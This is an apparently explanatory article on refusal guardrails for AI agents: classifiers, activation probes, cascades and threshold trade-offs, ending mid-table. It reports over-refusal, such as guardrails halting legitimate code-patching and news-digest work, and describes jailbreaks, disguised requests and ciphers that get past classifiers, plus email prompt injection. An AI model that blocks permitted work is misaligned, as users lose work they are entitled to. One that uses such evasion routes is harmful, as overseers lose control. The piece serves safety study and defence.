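# Refusal guardrails for AI agents: stopping on malicious input and the cost of false refusals

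## What a refusal guardrail is and the two mistakes it can make

A refusal guardrail is a safety mechanism that stops a language model from answering when the text looks malicious. It consists of a detector, called the moderator, and a rule that applies when the moderator flags something. The moderator scores the user's input, the model's output as it is being written, or the model's internal activity. If it flags, the rule ends generation and returns a refusal message or status code that the developer wrote in advance. These guardrails were first developed for chatbots, where a mistaken refusal deprives the user of one answer. AI companies now also use them with agents, which are language models that edit code, browse the web and run commands. A mistaken refusal can halt an agent's job halfway through.

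A Reddit user described such a halt in June 2026. For months, the user had relied on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to plan software features, write them and check the new code for security flaws. According to PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks fixes for code vulnerabilities*, a machine-written summary of the post, from about June 4 the safeguards blocked the session when a check found a vulnerability, so Claude could not repair code it had just written.

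When the moderator raises a flag, the program calling Claude receives a short record. The example in Anthropic's developer page *Handle streaming refusals* has the stop reason "refusal", the category "cyber" and one sentence: "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." The record does not identify the passage that triggered the flag.

The block was probably a mistake under Anthropic's own rules. Anthropic's help page *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* limited blocking to work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, and risky work that also has defensive uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability. Repairing one's own code fits neither category, and the page's October 2026 successor, *Cyber Verification Program*, lists patching known issues among the tasks open to every user. One anonymous complaint is weak evidence, and without a transcript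 nobody outside the company can check what text the moderator scored. The complaint is still plausible, because a repair and an attack both start from a precise description of the weakness.

### The agent's loop

An agent works in a cycle. The user gives an instruction, such as "fix the login bug", and a program around the model sends it to the model with a list of available tools, which is known as a model call. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request to do something such as open a file or run the tests. The program carries out the request, adds the tool result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a final answer.

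According to Anthropic's early documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, can edit files, run and fix tests, search a project's history and save finished changes to it. Fixing security flaws is an ordinary use of such an agent, and Anthropic promotes it. The company's guide to securing source code shows teams how to have the model find, verify and patch vulnerabilities in a loop.

Because an agent works in a loop, one instruction sets off many model calls, and each call gives the guardrail another chance to flag something. Much of the text in the conversation comes from files, web pages and test logs that the user may never have read.

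Mike Loukides, who writes for O'Reilly Radar, ran into the second mistake, a false refusal. He had Claude read about a dozen technology news sites every day and produce a digest. After a couple of months the routine stopped with a message that the model's safeguards had flagged it and "can sometimes flag legitimate cybersecurity work". When Loukides asked Claude in a separate session what had happened, Claude pointed to the words "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting" in the routine's description of one site, a description Claude had written. A model can only guess why its provider's moderator flagged something, but this guess has some support, because the routine ran again in a fresh session after Loukides reworded the descriptions.

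### Moderator refusals and model refusals

Language models also refuse without any moderator, because developers train them to decline harmful requests. On Anthropic's interface, a flag from the moderator arrives with the special stop reason, whereas a refusal by the model is ordinary text that software has to read in order to recognize. A tool built on top of the model may relay the moderator's message. When a user complained in the support forum of the code editor Cursor that *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, the reply was that the error came from Anthropic's moderation and that Cursor passed it through unchanged.

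Model refusals and guardrail blocks also differ in wording. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. The model declined in its own words in 77 percent of cases, and about 39 percent of those messages offered safer help instead. In another 2 percent, a safety filter blocked the request, which the researchers describe as a "maximally bare refusal", since the reply is not even in the model's voice. In the remaining cases, the models complied, wholly or in part. The 2 percent figure doesn't show how common guardrails are, because the 16 models included openly downloadable ones such as Llama and Qwen, and the researchers could count a block only where the interface reported one.

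*WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) provides the best measurement of what a separate moderator adds to a model's own ability to refuse. The paper introduces a moderator of the same name and tests it around an open model, Tulu-2, using 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 benign ones, all worded in the roundabout style of attempts to trick a model. Without safety training, Tulu-2 complied with 79.8 percent of the harmful prompts. Adding the moderator reduced that to 2.4 percent and raised refusals of benign prompts from zero to 0.4 percent. A version of Tulu-2 with safety training complied with 2.3 percent of the harmful prompts on its own. Adding the moderator reduced that to 0.7 percent and raised refusals of benign prompts from 1.2 to 1.7 percent.

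The moderator alone did nearly as well as training, and adding it to the trained model stopped about two thirds of the attacks that still succeeded after training. The result looks better than it is, because the same method generated both the test prompts and part of WildGuard's training data, and because 0.4 percent of the 250 benign prompts is a single prompt. Other moderators in the same experiment did much worse. The stricter version of Aegis-Guard, for example, let 12.4 percent of the attacks on the untrained model succeed and caused refusals of 16 percent of the benign prompts.

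A separate moderator is also quicker to change than the model behind it. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released that month. Within about three weeks, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new moderator that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases. It did not need to retrain Fable 5. The price was more flags on benign requests in routine coding and debugging, for which Anthropic gave no figure. (Fable 5 uses a fallback: the flagged request goes to a less capable model, and the user gets that model's answer.)

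### Harmful requests and prompt injections

Malicious text can reach an agent in two ways. The first is a harmful request, in which a malicious user asks for something like ransomware. The second is a prompt injection, in which the user is innocent but a third party has hidden an instruction in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, hoping the agent will follow it. For example, an agent that sorts a mailbox might read an email telling it to forward the owner's invoices to a stranger.

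A request for ransomware is harmful wherever it appears, but "Forward the invoices" is an ordinary instruction when the mailbox's owner gives it and becomes malicious only when it comes from the wrong source. A moderator that looks for dangerous subject matter will therefore miss many injections. It may also flag innocent pages, such as a news report that describes an attack but contains no instructions. Loukides, whose digest drew on such pages, acknowledges that a post on a news site could carry a hostile prompt, and adds that a model might mistake a published example of an attack for a command.

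The two cases also differ in whom the refusal affects. Refusing a user who asks for ransomware stops the person who meant harm. If the agent stops because a web page carried an injection, it prevents the theft but also ends the victim's legitimate task, and the attacker never sees the refusal. Some designs instead limit the agent's exposure to hostile text. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages gives the page to a separate model call and passes only that call's answer to the agent. This makes it harder for an injection to reach the agent, but the answer can still repeat what the page contained.

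### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

The moderator may score a request, a tool result or a whole conversation. Each item is either malicious or benign, and the moderator either flags it or lets it through. That gives four possible outcomes, two of which are mistakes. The table uses invented numbers for a test with 200 malicious and 800 benign items.

| | Malicious item | Benign item |
|---|---|---|
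| **Moderator flags it** | Correct block: 180 | False refusal: 40 |
| **Moderator lets it through** | Missed detection: 20 | Correct pass: 760 |

The *detection rate* is the share of malicious items that the moderator flags, here 180 of 200, or 90 percent. The *false-positive rate* is the share of benign items that it flags, here 40 of 800, or 5 percent. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are malicious, here 180 of 220, or about 82 percent. The *flag rate* is the share of all items that the moderator flags, here 220 of 1,000, or 22 percent.

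Every measure except the flag rate requires someone to first label each item as harmful or harmless, and people disagree about the labels. When Rao and colleagues had three annotators label each prompt in their test set as harmful or not, agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Anthropic's published list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity moderator should block includes penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its own systems. Anthropic concedes that security professionals do this work daily and that only the requester's identity and authorization separate it from crime, but it blocks the work until it has better ways to check. Refusing a hired tester is therefore correct under the policy, but it is still a false refusal because the request was benign. A false-positive rate that a developer computes against its own policy will not count such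 refusals.

Developers have begun to check identities for this reason. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet used OpenAI's and Anthropic's access programs for security work to have two models patch six serious vulnerabilities.

### Why a flag rate is not a false-positive rate

Companies often publish the one figure that needs no sorting. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, reports Anthropic's early finding that Fable 5's moderator set off a fallback in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. It is tempting to read this as "the moderator is wrong less than 5 percent of the time", but the flag rate mixes right and wrong flags. If *m* is the malicious share of the traffic, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

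flag rate = *m* × *d* + (1 − *m*) × *f*.

In the invented test, *m* was 20 percent and the flag rate was 22 percent. If only 1 percent of items were malicious, the same moderator's flag rate would drop to 5.85 percent, and its precision would also drop steeply. The flag rate alone also isn't enough to work out the false-positive rate. A flag rate of 5 percent is consistent with a false-positive rate of zero if every flagged item was malicious, or about 5 percent if none was.

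An average over all traffic also understates how often people who work in security or biology are flagged, because most sessions have nothing to do with those fields and don't come close to triggering the moderator. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports independent tests that ran into the safeguards. Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent. On a second benchmark, of agent tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it answered itself and 17.6 percent of those that the safeguards diverted to the weaker model, for a combined 22.0 percent. If every task belonged to one group or the other, the safeguards must have diverted roughly 15 percent of them. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure of 5 percent, which counts sessions rather than tasks, but it is more relevant to people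 who do similar work.

A drop in the flag rate can come from fewer false refusals, more missed attacks, or both. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a narrower moderator cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent. If the new moderator still catches everything malicious that the old one caught, the whole reduction came from false refusals, and the false-positive rate on that traffic fell by at least 85 percent. If it now misses some attacks, false refusals fell by less. Anthropic says it verified that the moderator still generally triggers on harmful content, but it published no detection rate with the 85 percent figure.

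### From word lists to streaming classifiers

The earliest filters compared a message with a list of forbidden words, so they could not distinguish a threat from a programmer's question about how to "kill" a running process. Researchers then trained classifiers to recognize abuse on social networks, and AI companies turned such classifiers into moderation endpoints, online services that take text and return a label or score for each kind of harm. Guard models came next. These are language models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, retrained to act as moderators. Rao and colleagues compared endpoints and guard models on five public collections of prompts, using a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and detection rate. OpenAI's moderation endpoint averaged 41.8, the first Llama Guard 74.4 and WildGuard 86.1. Part of that gap arises because OpenAI's endpoint was designed to detect toxic language,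 and many malicious requests are polite. Since its Claude 4 models, Anthropic has also run streaming classifiers, which check a reply as the model writes it and can cut it off partway through.

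## How the moderator scores a request

A moderator turns text into a number, and the guardrail refuses when that number passes the threshold. What the moderator can catch depends first on what it reads. Some moderators read only the user's input, some read only the model's answer, and some read both together. Others read the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Anthropic has built all four kinds to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and explained in papers of January 2025 and January 2026 why it moved from one to the next.

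### The input alone

The simplest design scores the conversation before the model starts to answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) made such a moderator by retraining Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, inexpensive model. A program pastes the conversation into a template that explains what counts as harmful and ends with the unfinished sentence "The dialog was". Language models assign a probability to every possible next word, so the probability of "harmful" there can serve as the score.

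An input classifier can block a request before the model writes anything, but it cannot catch harm that first appears in the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of an innocent question about pesticide toxicity whose answer drifts, several paragraphs in, toward production instructions. An input classifier also misses requests that an attacker has disguised well enough.

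As a deliberate safety margin, Anthropic's template has the classifier flag any conversation that tries to teach the model a cipher, whatever the hidden message is. A second classifier checked the answers without the questions, so it could not interpret a coded answer. As a result, a harmless request for help with a cipher puzzle can also be flagged.

### Rules for what is permitted

A classifier needs many labeled examples, and Sharma and colleagues generated theirs from a constitution, a list of rules in plain English. One part describes restricted content, which covers acquiring, producing or weaponizing the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly, and getting around the controls on buying them. The other, much longer part describes permitted content. It covers the chemistry of cooking, common medicines, batteries, wastewater treatment and high-school lab work.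 It also lists subjects outside chemistry, including harmful ones such as phishing scams, because this classifier was meant to detect only content about chemical weapons.

Some entries seem designed to keep the classifier from reacting to single phrases. The restricted rules mention purification and scaling up production, and the permitted ones include "Purification of natural gas" and "Scaling up production of agriculture".

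A version of Claude trained to comply with every request then wrote questions for each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model filtered out accidental refusals. The researchers created more examples by translating and rewording these and applying known attack styles. They also added ordinary conversations collected from contractors.

The permitted rules limit false refusals by making it harder for the classifier to rely on topic alone. Suppose the training data held only weapons requests and everyday chat. Chemistry would appear in nearly all the harmful examples and almost none of the harmless ones, so the classifier could do well by detecting chemistry. A student's question about acids would then score high, and the developer could avoid refusing it only by raising the threshold, which would let more attacks through. Adding examples of harmless chemistry forces the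 classifier to learn what separates them from weapons requests.

Sharma and colleagues tested this by training classifiers without the data from the permitted rules, while keeping the general pool of benign conversations. Including that data improved robustness to attacks by over 40 percent. Since reducing one kind of mistake increases the other, a developer could use the gain to reduce false refusals instead. In early experiments, the researchers also reduced false refusals directly by adding rules for subjects that a previous version had wrongly blocked.

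Classifiers made from a Claude model that had already received safety training did worse than those made from one without it. The researchers suspect that broader tendencies carried over from the safety training, such as treating all talk of explosives as harmful.

Anthropic's first prototype refused about 44 percent of Claude.ai traffic. An improved version refused about 1.74 percent under the same rules, and a version limited to chemical weapons added only 0.38 percentage points to the model's own refusal rate. The longer list of permitted content doesn't account for the whole drop, because the researchers also reset the thresholds and enlarged the training data.

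Chemists got more false refusals than the average user. On chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the chemical-weapons version flagged 26.05 percent, compared with 1.50 percent on chemistry questions from the easier test MMLU. In a sample of 1,000 benign chemistry conversations with a chatbot, the model itself refused 3.6 percent and the classifiers blocked another 3.4 percent. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of the exam questions by mistake, so the errors happen partly because small models are too weak at advanced chemistry to tell what is dangerous.

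### The output alone

Anthropic's second classifier, the output classifier, read only the model's answer. After the model wrote each token (a word or piece of a word), the classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, given the part written so far. Many openings are ambiguous, so a good classifier keeps the score low until the text becomes more specific. For example, "This compound forms when" could begin an encyclopedia entry or a recipe.

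Each training answer has a single label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Training compares the estimate at every token with that label and applies a penalty called binary cross-entropy. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so for a harmful answer it is about 0.1 when the estimate is 0.9 and about 2.3 when the estimate is 0.1.

In use, an answer stops as soon as one token pushes the score over the threshold, so only the highest score matters. Sharma and colleagues therefore began by training on the score at each token and gradually shifted the target to the highest score so far. Starting with the highest score would have made training unstable, because the classifier would then have learned from only one token in each answer.

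The output classifier usually flagged an answer before it became harmful. The researchers took 10,000 answers produced by attacks, and the system blocked 96.7 percent of them. When the output classifier stopped an answer, they cut it off at the token that triggered the flag. In 117 cases, or 1.17 percent of all the attacks, the text up to that point was already harmful. That figure assumes that the stream ends at the flag, but during Anthropic's test with paid attackers, a software fault let up to 128 more tokens through.

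In a sample of prompts from those attackers, about 14 percent succeeded against safety training alone. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2 percent, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5 percent. Anthropic made these prototype classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Later versions, made from the smaller Haiku, were cheaper and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

This design's weakness is that some answers are harmful only in light of the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers got past both classifiers by disguising the request and the answer. Such disguises also make the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA's hardest questions from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent and 49 percent. The gap between those two results worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers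 could find disguises that reduce the model's capability even less.

### The exchange

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier. It scores the prompt alone, then keeps scoring as the answer arrives, a batch of tokens at a time, with the whole conversation as context. This required no new kind of training, because the existing input classifier worked well when it was given the answer too. The exchange classifier used about 50 percent more compute than the two it replaced, because a larger model now had to process every answer.

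Anthropic compared the designs by paying red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its flaws, to get answers to eight questions about weapons. A high-risk vulnerability was an attack that worked on more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older, separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate is less than half as high, but it rests on only two finds. At the separate classifiers' rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four on average, and two or fewer about one time in five by chance.

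A classifier that receives both question and answer may still judge only the question. Lenin and colleagues found this in the first version of HaloGuard 2.0, an open moderator that scores each token of an answer with the prompt as context. They built 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, but one stayed safe and the other turned harmful partway through. The moderator flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9 percent of pairs, both answers in 45.8 percent, and neither in 40.4 percent. It never flagged only the safe answer, which would have happened in some pairs if it had been reading the answers badly. It was evidently basing its decision on the shared prompt.

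The training data had rewarded that shortcut because 97.8 percent of its 144,721 harmful answers were harmful from the first token, so the classifier rarely had to detect a change partway through. The researchers then trained a copy on 106,043 new answers, pairing each safe one with a harmful answer to the same prompt, and averaged the copy with the original. False positives on six test sets fell from 1,465 to 912. The pairs were necessary. In an earlier attempt, the researchers relabeled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding harmful counterparts. The false-positive rate halved, but the detection rate fell by 17 points because the moderator had begun to treat whole topics as safe.

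### The model's activations

The fourth kind of moderator is a probe, a very small classifier that takes the answering model's activations as input. The model already computes these numbers, so a probe adds almost no work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion per token.

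The probe's score at token *t* is

*p*ₜ = σ(*W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*).

Here *ψ*ₜ is a single list of the activations at that token from all the model's layers. *W* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant; both are learned in training. Multiplying each activation by its weight, then adding up the products and *b*, gives a raw score, *z*ₜ, which can be any number. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the raw score into a probability, so that 0 becomes 0.5 and large positive numbers come close to 1.

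Scores for single tokens jump around. A food-safety leaflet may contain the name of a toxin, and the score may leap at that word and fall back at the next. If the guardrail stopped at any single high score, a long answer would give it thousands of chances to make an irreversible mistake. Truly harmful instructions continue for many tokens, and the scores should stay high throughout. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the raw scores over the latest 16 tokens:

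*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

Suppose fifteen tokens have a raw score of −4 and one has +6. The +6 alone corresponds to a probability of 99.8 percent, but the average of all sixteen scores is about −3.4, or 3 percent, so the answer continues. Averaging over sixteen tokens worked best in tests, and much longer windows made the probe worse. In deployment, Anthropic uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number.

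Lenin and colleagues point out that a rule requiring a long run of high scores can never flag a harmful three-token answer. They add that average results hide this failure because such answers are rare in test sets. Their moderator flags an answer if two consecutive tokens score at least 0.70 or a single token scores at least 0.975.

The probe also needs a training method suited to answers that start harmlessly. Imagine two answers with the same first paragraph, one of which goes on to give dangerous instructions. Their labels are 1 and 0, so ordinary training would push the estimate for the shared paragraph toward 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this with a softmax-weighted loss, which gives each token its own weight in the penalty:

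*w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ/τ)

loss = Σₜ *w*ₜ × BCE(*y*, σ(*z̄*ₜ)).

BCE is the binary cross-entropy described above, *y* is the label of the whole exchange, and τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. If three tokens have smoothed scores of −3, −3 and 2, their weights are about 0.7, 0.7 and 98.7 percent. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, as long as it gives the harmful part a high score. In a harmless exchange, nearly all the weight falls on the token with the highest score, and training pushes that score down, which suits a guardrail because one false alarm is enough to end an answer.

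This probe let about 1.4 percent of attacks succeed in a test on about 7,000 attack exchanges, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1 percent of a public collection of chatbot conversations. That was almost as good as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more benign scientific requests, so using it alone would have wrongly refused scientists more often. A probe is also tied to the model whose activations it was trained on, whereas a text classifier can guard any model. The version that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses that model's activations.

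One advantage of probes is that they can flag a request before the model writes any problematic text. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes on live models, notes that the relevant signals are present while the model is still processing its input.

More elaborate probes replace the average with a learned memory. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained for the company Reflection AI on long agent sessions. It has about 350,000 parameters and updates a running summary of the conversation at every token. The researchers labeled each request, action or explanation separately, rather than whole sessions, so that the probe could learn not to flag a harmless reply to a harmful request. They set its threshold to flag at most 5 percent of benign sessions in a validation set. On new sessions,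 it detected 93.1 percent of the harmful passages, against 72.7 percent for Kimi K3, a general language model given the text and a written policy.

That comparison favors the probe, which was trained on more than a million passages labeled by the same procedure as the test data, while Kimi K3 was not. The ranking reversed on 3,217 benign coding sessions from another source, where the probe flagged 0.56 percent, or about one in 180, and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03 percent. However, the probe scored every token on this test, while Kimi K3 judged whole sessions.

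### The cascade

Anthropic's production system combines a probe with a text classifier in a cascade, an arrangement in which a cheap moderator checks everything and passes only suspicious cases to an expensive one. The probe scores every exchange while the model writes. If its score passes a first threshold, the exchange goes to an exchange classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two raw scores:

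*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).

If the combined score passes a second threshold, the user gets a refusal. If the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −4, the combined score is −0.7, or a probability of 33 percent. If the probe gives +6 instead, the combined score is +1.5, or 82 percent. A negative classifier score can therefore outweigh a mildly positive probe score but not a very high one.

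Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025, as a trial alongside normal service. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent of queries. At those rates, out of 100,000 queries, about 5,500 would go to the second stage and about 50 of those (0.9 percent) would end in a refusal. The other escalated queries would continue after some extra computation.

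This is why the first stage can be oversensitive, because its false alarms use computing time but only the second stage can turn them into refusals. If the probe scores an attack as safe, however, the classifier never receives it and can't correct the mistake.

The two stages work well together partly because they make different mistakes. On the attack exchanges, the probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less in their scores than two text classifiers did. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Google's models, where the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain 8 percent to a language model. Together they made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

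The table gives Cunningham and colleagues' results for the four systems, with the number of vulnerabilities behind each rate.

| System | Compute (separate classifiers = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand red-team queries | Vulnerabilities found | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 2 | 0.038% |
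| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 1 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the clearest result. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the final system uses about 1 percent as much compute as running the model. This is consistent with the table, since 3.5 percent of the earlier 23.7 percent overhead is about 0.8 percent.

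The evidence on security is weaker because the last rate is based on a single vulnerability. Combining the three systems that read the whole exchange gives firmer evidence. Red-teamers found 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries against those systems, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the separate classifiers. The comparison is still imperfect because Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns.

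Cunningham and colleagues' new system refused 0.05 percent of queries, about a third less than their own rebuild of the older design, which refused 0.073 percent of production traffic. They also compare the new rate with the 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper, a drop of almost nine tenths, but the rebuild is the better baseline because the 2025 figure measures something different. It is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. The 2026 figure is a share of queries, and one conversation can contain many queries. The 2025 rules also covered only chemical weapons.

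It also refused a larger share of queries than two of the systems that use more compute. The exchange classifier refused 0.038 percent and the cascade of two text classifiers 0.036 percent, so compared with the cascade, adding the probe cut compute by a factor of eight and came with about 14 more refusals per 100,000 queries. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* presents the cascade without the probe as the production system and reports its 0.036 percent rate. All of these rates count every flagged query, and the paper doesn't separate mistaken refusals from correct ones.

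### Open guard models

Developers who don't have Anthropic's classifiers can download a guard model. Lenin and colleagues compiled scores for many such models, partly from other teams' reports. The scores, again from 0 to 100, are averages over seven English test sets for prompts and six for answers.

| Guard model | Parameters | When it judges an answer | Score on prompts | Score on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
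| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | When complete | 75.9 | 68.9 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | When complete | 85.8 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 4 billion | When complete | 85.6 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 4 billion | At every token | 86.2 | 81.0 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 20 billion | When complete | 88.1 | 80.9 |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | When complete | 88.9 | 82.5 |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 4 billion | Reads prompts only | 92.1 | – |
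| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 billion | At every token | – | 83.6 |

Model size matters less than one might expect, as the smallest model in the table ties for the best score on answers. At the same size, the version of Qwen3Guard that judges an answer before it is complete scores 2.6 points lower on answers than the version that waits for the full answer. *SentGuard* (2026) takes an intermediate approach and scores an answer after each sentence.

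HaloGuard 2.0's score somewhat overstates its accuracy, because the researchers chose its decision rule on the same six test sets and designed its corrective training partly around its mistakes there. On those sets, it flagged 14.3 percent of the safe answers and missed 19.5 percent of the harmful ones. Its error rates on everyday traffic should be far lower, because the tests are full of difficult cases. The test labels are also unreliable. When the researchers reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version, they judged that the test's label was wrong in 19.4 percent and that 18.1 percent involved a disagreement about policy. A difference of one or two points between guards is therefore weak evidence of which one would refuse fewer innocent users.

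Some design differences may matter more to those users than the scores. GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Shieldstral apply a policy that the deployer writes, so a hospital could allow questions about overdose thresholds without retraining the model. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming version of Qwen3Guard that labels each token safe, unsafe or potentially controversial. The third label lets a developer treat borderline text differently from clearly harmful text.

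Other guards reason before judging. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) starts from ARBITER, a guard that writes out the most plausible innocent reading of a prompt, then the most plausible harmful one, and then compares them. This seems well suited to ambiguous requests, but writing the text takes time. The paper's model, LR-Guard, learns to imitate the three steps inside its activations and processes them in one pass, which makes it 19.4 times faster when it handles one prompt at a time. It can reconstruct the written reasoning afterward for inspection, but the reconstruction plays no part in the decision, so it may not show the real cause of a refusal.

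Reasoning brought only a small benefit in these tests. On WildGuard's test prompts, ARBITER scored 89.1 and LR-Guard 88.9, the same as WildGuard, which doesn't reason. The reasoning guards sometimes did better on prompts from a different source than their training data. When trained on the Aegis 2.0 collection and tested on WildGuard's prompts, ARBITER scored 84.2 and LR-Guard 82.9, while a guard without reasoning scored 82.1. These scores combine both kinds of mistake, so we can't tell from them whether weighing an innocent reading reduces false refusals.

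Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, argue that guards cause many false refusals by judging how risky a request is, when a safety-trained model would often have responded safely, with a warning or a refusal of its own. Their moderator, OutGuard, instead predicts from the model's activations whether the upcoming answer will be harmful. Its training data labels a request harmful only if the model's answer was harmful, so a harmful request that the model refused is labeled safe. OutGuard trains a separate classifier for each layer of the model, keeps those that perform well, and combines their votes.

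The researchers tested OutGuard on two models that accept images and text. On LLaVA 1.6, it blocked 7.5 percent of the safe cases and missed 5.5 percent of the harmful ones. The closest competitor, which they had retrained on the same data and labels, blocked 11.2 percent and missed 9.5 percent. On data from other sources, OutGuard blocked more of the safe cases, 20.8 percent.

It did much worse on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. It refused 58.4 percent of them with LLaVA and 63.2 percent with Qwen 3.5, while every other guard in the comparison refused between 70.8 and 100 percent. One likely reason is that the training data combined ordinary questions about pictures with harmful requests, but included few if any innocent requests that merely sound harmful. Anthropic's permitted rules were written to supply examples of that kind.

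## Setting the threshold: trading missed attacks against false refusals

The developer sets the threshold. Raising it makes the moderator flag fewer requests, so there are fewer false refusals but more missed attacks. Lowering it has the opposite effect. No setting eliminates both kinds of error, because the scores of benign and malicious requests overlap. A nurse who asks bluntly what dose of a drug is fatal may score higher than a poisoner who words the question carefully.

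### The ROC curve

Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. Each threshold gives one point. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the threshold is too high for any score to reach and nothing is flagged, to the top right, where a threshold of zero flags everything. A moderator that guessed at random would follow the straight diagonal between these corners, because to catch 30 percent of attacks it would have to flag 30 percent of benign requests too. A useful moderator's curve bulges toward the upper left corner, where the detection rate is 100 percent and the false-positive rate is zero.

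No real classifier stops every attack without any false refusals. Loukides points out that rejecting everything is the only sure way to stop every dangerous request, and letting everything through is the only sure way to avoid false refusals.

Changing the threshold reduces either missed attacks or false refusals but increases the other. With a better moderator, the developer can reduce both. Anthropic improved its moderator by training it on examples of harmless chemistry. When a company announces fewer false refusals, it may have built a better moderator, or it may have raised the threshold on the old one and accepted more missed attacks.

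### Rare attacks

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious, and the moderator catches 95 of those. Even a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent produces about 1,000 false refusals among the other 999,900 requests. Only about 9 percent of the flags (95 of 1,095) are correct, and the service refuses more than ten innocent requests for each attack it stops.

If the false-positive rate were 0.01 percent and the moderator still caught 95 attacks, there would be about 100 false refusals, and about 49 percent of the flags would be right. In the symbols used earlier for the flag rate,

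precision = *m* × *d* / (*m* × *d* + (1 − *m*) × *f*).

When attacks are rare, the false-positive rate *f* must be about as low as the malicious share *m*, here one in 10,000, for half the flags to be right. Few of the moderators described so far come near that rate. Alfano and colleagues set their probe to flag at most 5 percent of benign sessions in validation. At 5 percent, a million sessions with 100 malicious ones would produce about 50,000 false alarms. Anthropic's probe cascade flagged 0.05 percent of queries, or 500 in a million. If 100 of those million queries were malicious, at most one flag in five could be right. Companies don't publish the malicious share of their traffic, so outsiders can't calculate the actual proportion of flags that are right.

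Cutting the false refusal rate from 0.1 to 0.01 percent while still detecting 95 percent of attacks takes a better moderator. Raising the threshold on the old one would also reduce false refusals, but it would let more attacks through. The next table shows how many more for an invented moderator. Its raw scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for benign requests and one for malicious requests, with centers 4.735 standard deviations apart. The traffic is the same million requests with 100 attacks.

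| False-positive rate | Attacks caught, of 100 | False refusals | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
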